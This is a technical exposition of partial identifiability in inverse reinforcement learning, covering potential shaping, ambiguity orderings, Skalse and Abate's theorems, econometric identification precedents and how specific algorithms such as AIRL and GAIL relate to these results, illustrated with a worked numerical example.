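The data are usually a policy, which makes f and g behavioural models. But the equation works for anything one can compute from a reward function, such as the table of Q* values or a ranking of possible runs. Skalse and Abate call any function that computes such data from a reward function a "reward object". A reward object can also return a probability distribution, which covers an observer who only sees random samples, because unlimited samples reveal the distribution they come from.

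Unless stated otherwise, f = g from here on, so the algorithm has the right model of the agent. (When f and g differ, the algorithm solves the same equation with the wrong f, and the question becomes whether every solution is still close enough to R*.)

To satisfy the equation, R_H must do slightly more than make the observed behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate's main version of the optimality model returns the full set of optimal actions in each state, so R_H must give the same sets as the true reward. In the running example, the true payoffs (1 and 1 after A, 1.2 and 0 after B) make only B optimal at s0. A reward of zero everywhere makes both A and B optimal there, so it is not a solution. Ng and Russell's linear programme can return zero, so a theorem that assumes the equation doesn't automatically cover that programme.

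### Two rewards with the same behaviour

The equation usually has many solutions. One way to find more of them is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number and gives end states 0. Then replace R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s') when it enters state s' and loses Φ(s') when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to γΦ(s'), which cancels the extra reward.

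In the running example, let Φ be 1.2 at the state that B leads to and 0 everywhere else. The rewards then change as follows:

- choosing B at s0 pays 0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 instead of 0;
- after B, the better action pays 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 and the worse one pays 0 − 1.2 = −1.2;
- choosing A and both actions after A pay what they did before.

An optimal agent still values B at 1.08 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.08 and A at 0.9. The two actions after B still differ by 1.2, so a softmax over them gives the same probabilities of 0.769 and 0.231. The MCE agent's soft value after B is now log(e^0 + e^−1.2) = 0.263, so Qsoft(B) is 1.08 + 0.9 × 0.263 = 1.317, as before. Each of the three models therefore gives the same action probabilities as before.

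The two reward functions describe quite different people, though. With the original rewards, the person gets nothing from going to B and goes there for the reward of 1.2. With the shaped rewards, they enjoy going to B and, once there, act only to avoid a loss. The potential can also be as large as one likes. If Φ is 1,000 at the state after B, choosing B gives a reward of 900 and the two actions that follow give −998.8 and −1,000, but the person still behaves the same way.

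Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general proof. Shaping lowers every Q*(s, a) by Φ(s). To see why, put Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The right-hand side becomes

E[ R(s, a, S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} (Q*(S', a') − Φ(S')) ].

Since Φ(S') doesn't depend on a', it comes out of the maximum and cancels the +γΦ(S'), which leaves Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The Bellman equation has only one solution, so this must be the new Q*. The same argument works for the soft Bellman recursion, because subtracting a constant from every action value also lowers the soft maximum by that constant. Within each state, every action's value falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action and the output of a softmax stay the same.

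GenPQR's wrong answer in the earlier example was also a case of shaping, with a potential of 1 at the state after A and 0.9 at s0.

### Ambiguity and how to compare it

The ambiguity of a reward object f, written Am(f), is the grouping of all reward functions into classes, where R1 and R2 belong to the same class exactly when f(R1) = f(R2). If the data come from f, the class containing R* is the set of solutions to the equation, and the algorithm could end at any of them.

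An object f is no more ambiguous than another object g if

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2) for all R1 and R2.

Skalse and Abate write this as Am(f) ⪯ Am(g). It means that every class of f lies inside a class of g, so f makes all the distinctions that g makes and possibly more. In the running example, one can compare the original rewards with the shaped ones and with a version that doubles every payoff:

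| Reward function | Q* of A and B at s0 | Q* of the two actions after B | Boltzmann probability of B, β = 1 | Optimal first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9, 1.08 | 1.2, 0 | 0.545 | B |
| Shaped, with Φ = 1.2 after B | 0.9, 1.08 | 0, −1.2 | 0.545 | B |
| Doubled | 1.8, 2.16 | 2.4, 0 | 0.589 | B |

The original, shaped and doubled reward functions all have different Q* values. The original and shaped rewards give the same Boltzmann policy, while the doubled rewards give a different one. The optimal actions are the same for all three.

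Am(f) has two readings. If f is the source of the data, Am(f) shows what the data can reveal, and smaller classes are better. If f is instead what someone wants to compute from the learned reward, any reward function in the same class as R* will do, so Am(f) shows how much error the user can tolerate, and larger classes are better. Data from f are good enough for computing g exactly when Am(f) ⪯ Am(g).

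Suppose the data are a Boltzmann policy and the user wants an optimal policy for the same environment. The most probable action in each state of a Boltzmann policy is also the optimal one, so two reward functions with the same Boltzmann policy must have the same optimal actions. The data are therefore good enough, whether the algorithm ends at the original rewards or the shaped ones. If the data are instead an optimal policy and the user wants a Boltzmann policy, the data are not good enough, because the original and doubled rewards have the same optimal actions but lead a Boltzmann agent to pick B at different rates. A user who wants to know whether the person enjoys going to B needs the reward function itself, which none of the three standard models can supply.

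The order is partial, because two objects can each make a distinction that the other doesn't. It also doesn't measure how bad an ambiguity is. If f is strictly less ambiguous than g, the difference could be trivial or large, and telling which requires a distance between reward functions.

### Ambiguity is inherited

Whatever one computes from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object. Suppose g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h and every reward function R. If f(R1) = f(R2), then

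g(R1) = h(f(R1)) = h(f(R2)) = g(R2),

so Am(f) ⪯ Am(g). That is the whole proof. The converse is true as well: if Am(f) ⪯ Am(g), a suitable h exists. For any output x of f, let h(x) be g(R) for some R with f(R) = x. It makes no difference which R one picks, because they all give the same g(R). So Am(f) ⪯ Am(g) amounts to saying that g(R) can in principle be worked out from f(R), although perhaps not cheaply.

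The function h is not always obvious. In the running example the MCE agent picks A more often than B, so its most probable first action is not the optimal one. An observer can still find the optimal action from the MCE policy. As with GenPQR, they take the logarithm of each action probability and treat it as a reward. This turns out to be the true reward after shaping, with the soft value of each state as its potential, so it has the same optimal actions. Planning with these rewards and γ = 0.9 gives

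- for A, −0.595 + 0.9 × (−0.693) = −1.219;
- for B, −0.802 + 0.9 × (−0.263) = −1.039.

The end state adds the same amount to both. B's total is 0.18 higher than A's, as it is under the true reward, even though the agent prefers A in practice.

The lemma is most useful for proving that something can't be done. If f is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from f. In the earlier choice between a sure reward and a gamble, changing the gamble's payoffs from 2 and 0 to 4 and −2 leaves every Q* value unchanged, because Q* depends only on the expected reward of each action. An agent that chooses using only Q* will therefore behave the same way in both cases, whether it takes the best action, applies a softmax, or takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. An observer can't tell from its behaviour which payoffs the gamble has. This holds for the optimality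 and Boltzmann models, and for any other rule that depends only on Q*.

The lemma does not cover the 2008 path model. Under that model the agent gambles more often at the higher stakes, so the predictions depend on more than Q*. Skalse and colleagues list the 2008 paper among methods that assume Boltzmann rationality, but that classification is not enough to apply their theorem about Boltzmann policies to it. A general proof is useful for an algorithm only if the algorithm's behavioural model has been identified correctly.

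### What one proof covers

Suppose R1 and R2 are in the same class of Am(f). An agent with reward R1 and an agent with reward R2 then produce the same data, so a program that gets no other information about the reward gives the same answer for both, or the same distribution of answers if it makes random choices. If the two rewards require different answers, any answer the program gives is wrong for at least one of them. This is true of any such program, whether or not it satisfies f(R_H) = f(R*), including Ramachandran and Amir's sampler from 2007 and the neural network of Bajgar and colleagues from 2026.

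Positive results depend on the equation holding. If every reward function in the class of R* is good enough for the user, then so is any algorithm that ends at one of them. This guarantee doesn't cover an algorithm that stops early or that searches a set of reward functions containing no solution. An algorithm may also prefer some solutions to others because of a prior or a penalty. Such a preference, which Skalse and Abate call an inductive bias and deal with separately, can accurately reflect what people are like in general.

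The method also separates errors that more data would fix from errors that it wouldn't. Suppose an observer watches a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 make n first moves and estimates the gap between the values of B and A, which is actually 0.18. The standard error of that estimate is about 2/√n. After 100 moves it is 0.2, too large to tell which action the agent values more, and after 10,000 it is 0.02. But even after 10,000 moves, the reward for choosing B could still be 0, 1.08 or 900. Someone whose program returns an implausible reward for choosing B needs to know this before collecting more demonstrations or looking for a better optimiser.

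The same reasoning can help someone decide what data to collect before anyone has written a program. Suppose they could collect either the Q* values or the total return of every complete run. The shaped rewards in the running example give every complete run the same return as the original rewards but have different Q* values, while the two gambles have the same Q* values but different returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources like these, each of which makes a distinction the other can't, always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either has alone. If the Q* values alone determined as much as both sources together, they would determine the returns, and they don't. Skalse and colleagues also observe that most of the sources they examined have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so combining them often gains little.

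Am(f) also gives a fair standard for judging a program. No program can tell the original rewards from the shaped ones using behaviour alone, so being unable to do so is not a flaw. But a program that has plenty of Boltzmann data and the right β, and still can't tell the original rewards from the doubled ones, is failing to use information in the data.

### The precedent in econometrics

Since the 1940s, economists have asked what unlimited data would determine before asking how to estimate it. They call the first question identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits the term "identifiability" to Koopmans, whose standard example is a market for a single good. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) supposes that demand and supply are straight lines that shift at random from one period to the next. The economist sees only the price and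 quantity at which they cross.

For instance, suppose demand is q = 10 − p and supply is q = 2 + p, each with a random shift. Koopmans imagines a prankster who averages the two equations, weighting demand by two thirds and supply by one third, to get q = 7.33 − 0.33p, again with a random shift. This line slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and every observed pair of price and quantity satisfies it because it satisfies both original equations. If the prankster presents the line as the demand curve, no amount of data can show otherwise. The line plays the same role here as shaped rewards do in IRL.

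An extra assumption about how the data arise can help. If rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand, the prankster's mixture cannot be the demand curve, because it contains rainfall. An economist can then recover the true demand curve, but not the supply curve. If rainfall turns out not to affect supply, the assumption does not help.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, goes further and calls identification the core problem of those sciences. He argues that larger samples would sharpen the conclusions researchers already draw, but that new kinds of conclusion require new assumptions or different data. He also warns that a very general study of identification can produce only "sterile theorems". The inheritance lemma might be one of these on its own, since it follows from the definitions in one line. The framework becomes informative when someone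 works out Am(f) for a model that people use. Skalse and colleagues did so for the Boltzmann and MCE policies, which determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same.

The closest precedent is Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). They study agents who choose among a few alternatives in each of two periods and whose payoffs include random extras that only the agent sees. They call two sets of parameters observationally equivalent if both predict the same choice probabilities, the same relation that defines Am(f). Rust had already shown that the data don't determine the parameters. Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what an economist has to supply: the discount factor, the distribution of the random extras, and the agent's present and future payoffs from one reference alternative. Exactly one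 set of current payoffs for the other alternatives then fits the data. With different supplied values, a different set fits equally well.

Their proof also leads directly to an estimator, because it contains a formula that turns choice probabilities into payoffs. One can estimate the probabilities by counting choices and then put them into the formula. In this case, the algorithm came from studying the model.

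Magnac and Thesmar count the discount factor among the unknowns, whereas Skalse and Abate build it into f, along with the transition function and β or α. If the log-probabilities of the MCE agent in the running example are again treated as rewards, the soft value of every state is zero, so the discount factor multiplies only zeros and any value of it fits. An agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future, would pick B with the same probability of 0.448. But that agent's best first move is A, since −0.595 is more than −0.802, while for an agent with γ = 0.9 it is B. Two observers who disagree about γ can therefore infer different optimal actions from the same policy. Economists generally choose a value for γ, and Abbring (2020) notes that choice data don't identify the discount factor without further restrictions. Am(f) describes only the ambiguity that remains after someone has chosen γ correctly.

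### A guarantee for one algorithm

By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that one of the returned policies will perform at most ε worse than the expert follows from their algorithm's stopping rule. The algorithm stops only when, for every allowed choice of weights, including the true weights, at least one policy found so far scores at most ε below the expert. A program with a different stopping rule or method of choosing weights would need a new argument.

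The algorithm can satisfy this guarantee without learning anything about the reward. Suppose its first policy happens to match the expert's feature totals exactly. The margin is then zero for any weights, so the algorithm stops at once and its final weights are arbitrary. These weights may not make the expert's behaviour optimal. In that case they don't solve f(R_H) = f(R*) for the optimality model, so a theorem about the solutions to that equation doesn't apply to them. The guarantee doesn't apply to them either, because it is about policies. The impossibility argument does apply. If the expert is optimal and the algorithm's only input is the expert's behaviour, no refinement of the margin or the stopping rule can enable it to determine whether the payoffs are 1 and 1.2 or twice as much.

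## When does a result about the model hold for a particular algorithm?

A guarantee about a behavioural model f concerns the solutions of f(R_H) = g(R*), where R_H is the learned reward, R* is the true one and g is the process that produced the behaviour. It carries over to a particular program under four conditions:

- the program has the agent's exact policy, in every state;
- the program ends at a compatible reward, meaning one that f maps to exactly that policy;
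- f can produce that policy from some reward function;
- the program searches the same class of reward functions that the theorem covers.

An impossibility result holds under much weaker conditions. It applies to every algorithm whose only data is the behaviour, provided that either of the two rewards in question could be the true one.

Even unlimited data don't always reveal the exact policy. In the running example, an optimal agent that starts at s0 always goes to B, so an observer could watch a million runs without learning what it would do after A. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable by some policy, but a particular agent may not visit them all. Boltzmann and MCE agents eventually visit every state because they take every action with nonzero probability, but this can take many runs. A Boltzmann agent with β = 50 goes to A about once in 8,100 runs.

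The condition that f can produce the policy holds automatically when f = g, but it can fail otherwise. The Boltzmann model can produce exactly the policies that give every action a positive probability. If an agent always picks B over A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their values grows, and it never reaches a maximum. A program that only maximises likelihood will therefore never converge, and one with a penalty will stop at a gap that depends on the penalty. Skalse and Abate (2023) expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing action as merely rare, so that one could drop the condition. That seems right if the user only wants to know which action is best, but the size of the gap would still depend on the program's settings.

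The class of reward functions affects what can be ambiguous, as Skalse and colleagues note. Their theorems allow a reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. In many programs it depends only on the state and action, which leaves a single number for the gamble described earlier. At even odds, that number is 1 both for a gamble that pays 2 or 0 and for one that pays 4 or −2. This removes the ambiguity between the two gambles, but only because the program can't represent the difference. If the chance of winning rose to three in four, the gambles would be worth 1.5 and 2.5, but the program would still assign 1 to both.

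A class can also be too small to contain any compatible reward. For example, if rewards depend only on the current state, the two actions after B must be equally good because both lead to the end state, so no reward in the class makes an agent choose between them with probabilities 0.769 and 0.231.

### Choosing among compatible rewards

A program that meets all four conditions still has to choose one compatible reward, and programs differ in how they choose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes most existing methods as returning an arbitrary member of the compatible set. In the maximum-entropy methods, for instance, the numerical optimiser determines which compatible reward is returned.

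Suppose a program instead picks the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squared payoffs. For a Boltzmann agent with the original payoffs, it would return about 0.13 for choosing A, −0.13 for choosing B, 0.06 for either action after A, and 0.54 and −0.66 for the two actions after B. This reward fits the behaviour exactly and describes someone who mildly dislikes going to B.

The strongest objection to analysing models instead of algorithms is that when a theorem requires every compatible reward to be good enough, an algorithm may fail that requirement because of rewards it would never return. An algorithm that selects sensibly among the compatible rewards might still succeed.

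In an appendix, Skalse and Abate represent an algorithm's preference, or inductive bias, as a function I that takes a policy x and returns a compatible reward, so that f(I(x)) = x. Let u be whatever the user wants to compute from the reward. The algorithm succeeds if u(I(f(R))) = u(R) for every true reward R. By their Theorem 77, it succeeds exactly when Am(f) ⪯ Am(u), which is also the condition for success when the analysis leaves out I.

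The proof is short in both directions:

- Suppose Am(f) ⪯ Am(u). The rewards I(f(R)) and R produce the same data under f, so they give the same u.
- Suppose the program succeeds for every R, and take any R1 and R2 with f(R1) = f(R2). The program sees the same data in both cases and returns the same reward, R_H. Success means that u(R1) = u(R_H) and u(R_H) = u(R2), so u(R1) = u(R2).

If one inductive bias succeeds for every true reward, every inductive bias does. Choosing an answer at random doesn't change this. If two true rewards give the same data but need different answers, the program's probabilities of giving those answers add up to at most 1, so it is right at most half the time for at least one of the rewards.

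### When the model is also wrong

Theorem 79 extends the result to a program whose model differs from the process behind the data. It needs a standard P for calling two reward functions equivalent. They might have the same optimal policies, for example, or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate call f P-robust to misspecification with g if

1. f(R1) = g(R2) implies that R1 and R2 are equivalent;
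2. f can produce every policy that g produces;
3. f(R1) = f(R2) implies that R1 and R2 are equivalent;
4. f and g are different.

The version with an inductive bias replaces requirement 1 with "I(g(R)) is equivalent to R, for every R" and requirement 3 with "I(f(R)) is equivalent to R, for every R". According to the theorem, f meets one version exactly when it meets the other.

The original version implies the new one. Since f maps the reward I(g(R)) to g(R), requirement 1 makes I(g(R)) equivalent to R, and requirement 3 makes I(f(R)) equivalent to R. Conversely, the new version implies requirement 3 by the argument for Theorem 77. For requirement 1, suppose f(R1) = g(R2). Given this policy, the program returns a single reward, which is equivalent to R1 because the policy is f(R1), and to R2 because the policy is also g(R2). Hence R1 and R2 are equivalent.

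The result depends heavily on requirement 3, under which the program must succeed on agents that follow f even though real agents follow g. Take three reward functions a, b and c, where b and c are equivalent and a is not equivalent to either. The model f maps a and b to policy x, and c to policy y. Real agents with reward a follow x, and those with b or c follow y. A program that infers a from x can be right about all real agents, while one that infers b from x is wrong about every real agent with reward a. The program's inductive bias therefore determines whether it is right about these agents, but neither program meets the definition, because f(a) = f(b).

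Skalse and Abate include requirement 3 to exclude cases, such as I(x) = a, where the blind spots of f happen to be harmless because of how g works. Whoever chose I(x) = a either was lucky or knew something about g. The requirement seems reasonable, since a designer with such knowledge could usually put it into f directly. But it makes the theorem's notion of success stricter than being right about the people one actually observes.

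### When nearly right is good enough

An equivalence relation also treats a tiny error as a complete failure. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with a single choice between three actions. The data leave two possible rewards. Under one, the actions pay 1, 0 and 0. Under the other, they pay 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The optimal actions differ, so Am(f) ⪯ Am(u) fails for a user who wants an optimal policy. But always taking the first action loses at most Δ, which may be negligible. (Mixing the first two actions can do slightly better. If the first has probability 1/(1 + Δ), the worst loss is Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli suggest an even mixture, but that would lose 1/2 if the first reward is the true one.)

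With a distance d between reward functions, the choice among compatible rewards does make a difference, though a limited one. The diameter of a class is the largest distance between two of its members. If R1 and R2 are in the same class and δ apart, a program returns the same R_H for both, and the triangle inequality gives

δ = d(R1, R2) ≤ d(R1, R_H) + d(R_H, R2).

At least one of the two errors is therefore δ/2 or more. If no pair of rewards in the class is exactly δ apart, this argument shows only that the worst error comes arbitrarily close to δ/2. A program that returns a reward near the middle of the class may keep its worst error to δ/2, while the error of one that returns a reward at the edge could be as large as δ.

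Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the midpoint of the range of answers compatible with the feedback. In their experiment, a simulated person drives along a three-lane road and values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program has to estimate how much more this person values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The midpoint is 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. Halving the worst-case error is useful, but the range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback still doesn't establish which policy the person prefers.

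The middle point that minimises the worst-case error may not be a compatible reward. Suppose the data and some outside knowledge leave only 0.8 and 1.2 as possible values for a payoff. An answer of 1.0 is always wrong by 0.2, while choosing one of the two possible values risks an error of 0.4. A program designed to answer 1.0 has a better worst case, but it violates the condition that it end at a compatible reward.

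Skalse and Abate conclude that inductive bias can't change their results by much. They mostly use a distance called STARC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is small when optimising one reward function in place of the other can lose little reward. A reward function and its negative are 1 apart, and a reward of zero everywhere is 1/2 away from any reward that prefers some policies to others. If a class has diameter 1, even the best possible bias leaves a worst-case error of at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering with the zero reward, whatever the data.

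If the classes of f have a small diameter, it makes little difference which reward the algorithm picks from a class. Suppose f(R1) = g(R2), where R1 and R2 are ε apart, and the classes of f have diameter at most δ. For an agent with reward R2, any compatible reward the algorithm returns is within δ of R1 and hence at least ε − δ from R2. A clever choice could matter much only for classes of intermediate diameter, and Skalse and Abate find that most of the classes they study have a diameter of either zero or close to 1.

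### What a good prior can do

All of these results require success for every possible true reward, which someone using IRL on actual people may not need. Suppose 95 per cent of travellers get nothing from going to B itself, and the other 5 per cent have the shaped rewards, under which they enjoy going there. A program that always returns the original rewards is right about 95 per cent of them, and Theorem 77 implies only that it is wrong about somebody.

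The figure of 95 per cent can't come from the travellers' behaviour, however. If R1 and R2 are compatible with the same policy, any demonstrations D are equally likely under both, so Bayes' rule gives

P(R1 | D) / P(R2 | D) = P(R1) / P(R2).

More data does not change the odds set by the prior. If the true split were even, the program would fit the data just as well and be wrong about half the travellers. So a good prior can help a great deal, but we need other evidence that it is good, such as asking people whether they enjoy the trip.

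Skalse and Abate consider several ways of building in such knowledge. One is to rule out certain true rewards but still let the program return any compatible reward. This hardly affects their main negative results, because for every true reward they find a compatible one that is very different by the relevant standard. One therefore has to restrict the program as well. For example, knowing that a traveller gets nothing from going to B doesn't help if the program can still return a reward of 900 for it.

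Positive results still hold when both the true and the learned reward must lie in a smaller set. If every compatible reward was good enough before, the remaining ones still are, and the largest class diameter can't grow. (Skalse and Abate state that the smallest diameter can't grow either, but it can if the restriction removes the smallest class altogether.) Negative results may no longer hold, because the restriction can remove one of the two rewards that a program would confuse, as it must when the set has only one member.

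Skalse and Abate's example for the discount factor is a set of reward functions that each reward a single transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so a general result about wrong discounts no longer applies. In the 2023 paper, they explain that with only one rewarded transition, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. That is true if each action has only one possible outcome. But suppose one route is certain to reach the reward, and another gets there a step sooner with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. The certain route is better only if γ is above 0.9, so an observer with the wrong γ could still misread the choice.

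Restricting the rewards doesn't create new kinds of tolerance to a wrong model, either. Suppose f is P-robust to misspecification with g on the smaller set. Define g' to equal g on that set and f everywhere else. By Theorem 82, f is then P-robust to misspecification with g' on all reward functions, provided that it meets requirement 3 there. The restriction therefore only lets one ignore how agents with excluded rewards would behave. Theorem 83 is the version for distances, where an error of ε on the smaller set becomes at most 2ε on the full one. Its proof needs the classes of f to have diameter at most ε, but the theorem as stated allows 2ε, for which the same argument gives only a bound of 3ε.

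If a model's policies change continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. For example, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes an action with probability 0.5005 if it is better than the alternative by 0.002, and with probability 0.4995 if it is worse by the same amount. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not exclude such cases, because adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards makes them big without changing either policy (Theorem 84). A useful restriction would have to limit how small the difference in value between actions can be.

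### Rewards that are probably simple

The last extension treats the true reward as random. Suppose the true reward lies in a set of "likely" rewards with probability at least 1 − δ, and the program returns a member of this set whenever a compatible one exists. If the guarantee holds within the set, the program is right with probability at least 1 − δ. Skalse and Abate suggest using a set of simple rewards, or of sparse rewards, which are zero for most transitions.

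Sparsity doesn't work well in the running example. The true payoffs include three that aren't zero: 1 and 1 after A, and 1.2 after B. Five other reward functions give the same Boltzmann policy with only two:

| Choosing A | Choosing B | Either action after A | Better action after B | Worse action after B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| −0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
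| 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

A program that looks for the sparsest compatible reward will return one of these and never the true one. The five also disagree on whether the person likes going to B. The probabilistic guarantee therefore requires both that the set probably contains the true reward and that its members agree on what the user wants to know. A general preference for simple answers doesn't ensure either condition.

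### Checking the families

With finite data, the posterior in a Bayesian method is spread over rewards that aren't compatible with the true policy. In the earlier example with six moves to B and four to A, the posterior mean for the better payoff after B was about 1.04, which matches neither candidate. With unlimited data from a correct model, the posterior concentrates on compatible rewards, as long as the prior doesn't exclude them. If the prior also covers the same class of rewards as the theorem, a sample from the posterior then meets all the conditions.

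The posterior mean is also compatible, because averaging compatible rewards gives a compatible reward under all three standard models. For the Boltzmann and MCE models, compatible rewards differ only by shaping and by changes that keep each action's expected reward the same, and averaging two such changes gives another. For the optimality model, an action that is worse than the best under both rewards is also worse under their average. However, the mean may not match anyone's actual rewards. For example, if half the travellers have the original rewards and half have the shaped ones, the mean gives 0.54 for choosing B and then 0.6 or −0.6.

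This argument assumes that β is known. A gap of 0.18 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.36 with β = 0.5, but averaging the two gaps and the two values of β gives a gap of 0.27 with β = 0.75, which predicts slightly different choices.

**Margin methods.** Whether Ng and Russell's linear programme returns a compatible reward depends on its penalty λ, and the user cannot work out the right range for λ from the data. In the running example, the true rewards make B the only optimal first action, both actions optimal after A, and one action optimal after B. With payoffs restricted to between −1 and 1, the programme returns a reward with exactly these optimal actions if λ is between 1 and 1.9. Below 1, it makes one action after A strictly better than the other, and above 1.9 it returns a reward of zero everywhere.

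Margin methods with slack, such as maximum margin planning, largely ignore how often an agent makes mistakes, as shown earlier. The reward they return may well have the right optimal action, but one would have to prove this separately, because that reward doesn't solve the equation for the Boltzmann model.

**Likelihood with a penalty.** A penalty of fixed total size has less influence as data accumulate, because the log-likelihood grows in magnitude with every observation and the penalty doesn't. In the limit the program returns a compatible reward, and the penalty only decides which one. If the penalty is instead applied to each observation, it grows with the data and keeps its influence. For the expert who chooses the first of two actions 70 per cent of the time, the compatible weight is θ = 0.847. With a penalty of 0.05θ² per observation, the program settles at θ = 0.583 and predicts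 64 per cent, even with unlimited data. Guarantees about compatible rewards don't cover this program, because the penalty stops it from returning one even when the data are sufficient to find it.

AIRL with state-only rewards searches a smaller class of rewards than the theorems about the MCE model consider, which can be an advantage. According to Lazzati and Metelli, AIRL's guarantee assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment has certain further properties. In a modified version of the running example, the state after A gives a reward of 1 and the state after B gives 1.2, whatever the agent does there. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ would normally make it depend on the next state, and avoids this at s0 only if Φ is the same after A as after B. AIRL, trained to convergence, therefore learns that the reward after B is 0.2 higher, a difference the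 general theorem would have left undetermined. The two rewards could still be 1 and 1.2 or −5 and −4.8, because this small environment gives the agent no choice that would distinguish these possibilities.

In the original example, the two actions after B have different rewards but lead to the same state. No state-only reward fits this, so AIRL can't find a compatible one and the guarantee doesn't apply. The user could at least notice the problem, because the predicted probabilities of the two actions would be equal and the observed ones are not.

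Once GAIL's training succeeds, a reward computed from its discriminator is the same everywhere. An MCE agent with that reward would take the two actions after B equally often, instead of 77 and 23 per cent of the time. The discriminator's reward is therefore not compatible with the behaviour it helped to imitate, and positive results about the MCE model don't apply to it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants imitation. Lazzati and Metelli describe several imitation methods as minimising a policy's worst shortfall against the expert over a set of possible rewards, and a user of such a policy never has to know which reward is true. Someone who wants a reward from GAIL can discard the discriminator and take the logarithm of the learned policy, as GenPQR does.

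## How much of the reward can any algorithm with a given model recover?

Suppose the agent follows the assumed model exactly and an algorithm finds a reward compatible with the agent's behaviour. How close that reward must be to the true one depends on the model and the environment. Skalse and Abate work this out for all three standard models.

Under the Boltzmann and MCE models, two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour as it was. One is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. The other is S'-redistribution, named after the random next state S'. Two rewards R1 and R2 differ by S'-redistribution if

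E[R1(s, a, S')] = E[R2(s, a, S')] for every state s and action a,

where S' follows the environment's transition function τ. Such a change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the action's average. The gambles that pay 2 or 0 and 4 or −2 at even odds differ in this way. So do any two rewards that disagree only about transitions that never happen. In the running example, B never leads to the state after A, so the reward for choosing B and landing there could be 0 or −100 without any effect on behaviour.

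### Two standards for a learned reward

The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, which is enough for someone who will compute an optimal policy and use it. The stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order by expected return. This matters if the best policy is unavailable, for example because a safety rule forbids it or the planner stops early, and someone has to choose among the rest.

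Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 26) that two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. None of these transformations changes the order. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the return of every run by −Φ(s), where s is the starting state, so every policy's expected return moves by the same amount. S'-redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged, and multiplying by a positive constant preserves every comparison.

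Having the same optimal policies allows much more freedom. By Theorem 27, R2 has the same optimal policies as R1 exactly when some function ψ of states satisfies

E[R2(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R1 and for no others. The function ψ is the optimal value of each state under R2. One can pick any values for the states, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and give every other action any reward that leaves it short.

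In the running example, the worse action after B has a reward of 0. If its reward were 1.1, still below the better action's 1.2, the optimal actions would stay the same but the ordering would change. Going to B and then taking the worse action has a return of 0 under the true reward, less than the 0.9 from going to A. Under the new reward, its return is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, more than the return from going to A.

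### Reading action values off the policy

A Boltzmann agent's log-probabilities are β times its action values, minus a term that is the same for every action in a state. Subtracting the largest log-probability in the state removes that term:

[log π(a|s) − max_{a'} log π(a'|s)] / β = Q*(s, a) − max_{a'} Q*(s, a').

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a). It is zero for the best action, and for any other action it is minus the return the agent loses by taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards. In the running example with β = 1, the advantages are −0.18 for A, −1.2 for the worse action after B and 0 for everything else. One can also compute the policy from the advantages, so the two contain exactly the same information about the reward.

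The policy says nothing about how good it is to be in a state in the first place. Suppose the observer guesses a value v(s) for each state. Since Q*(s, a) = v(s) + A*(s, a), the Bellman equation then gives

E[R(s, a, S')] = v(s) + A*(s, a) − γE[v(S')].

Every guess v produces a compatible reward, and replacing v with v' changes that reward by potential shaping with Φ = v − v'. The equation fixes only the average over next states, so the reward can also vary by S'-redistribution. These are the only two ways it can vary, so a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution (Theorem 45).

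Theorem 46 gives the same answer for the MCE model. In this model, α log π(a|s) equals Qsoft(s, a) minus the soft value of the state, and the observer has to guess the soft values.

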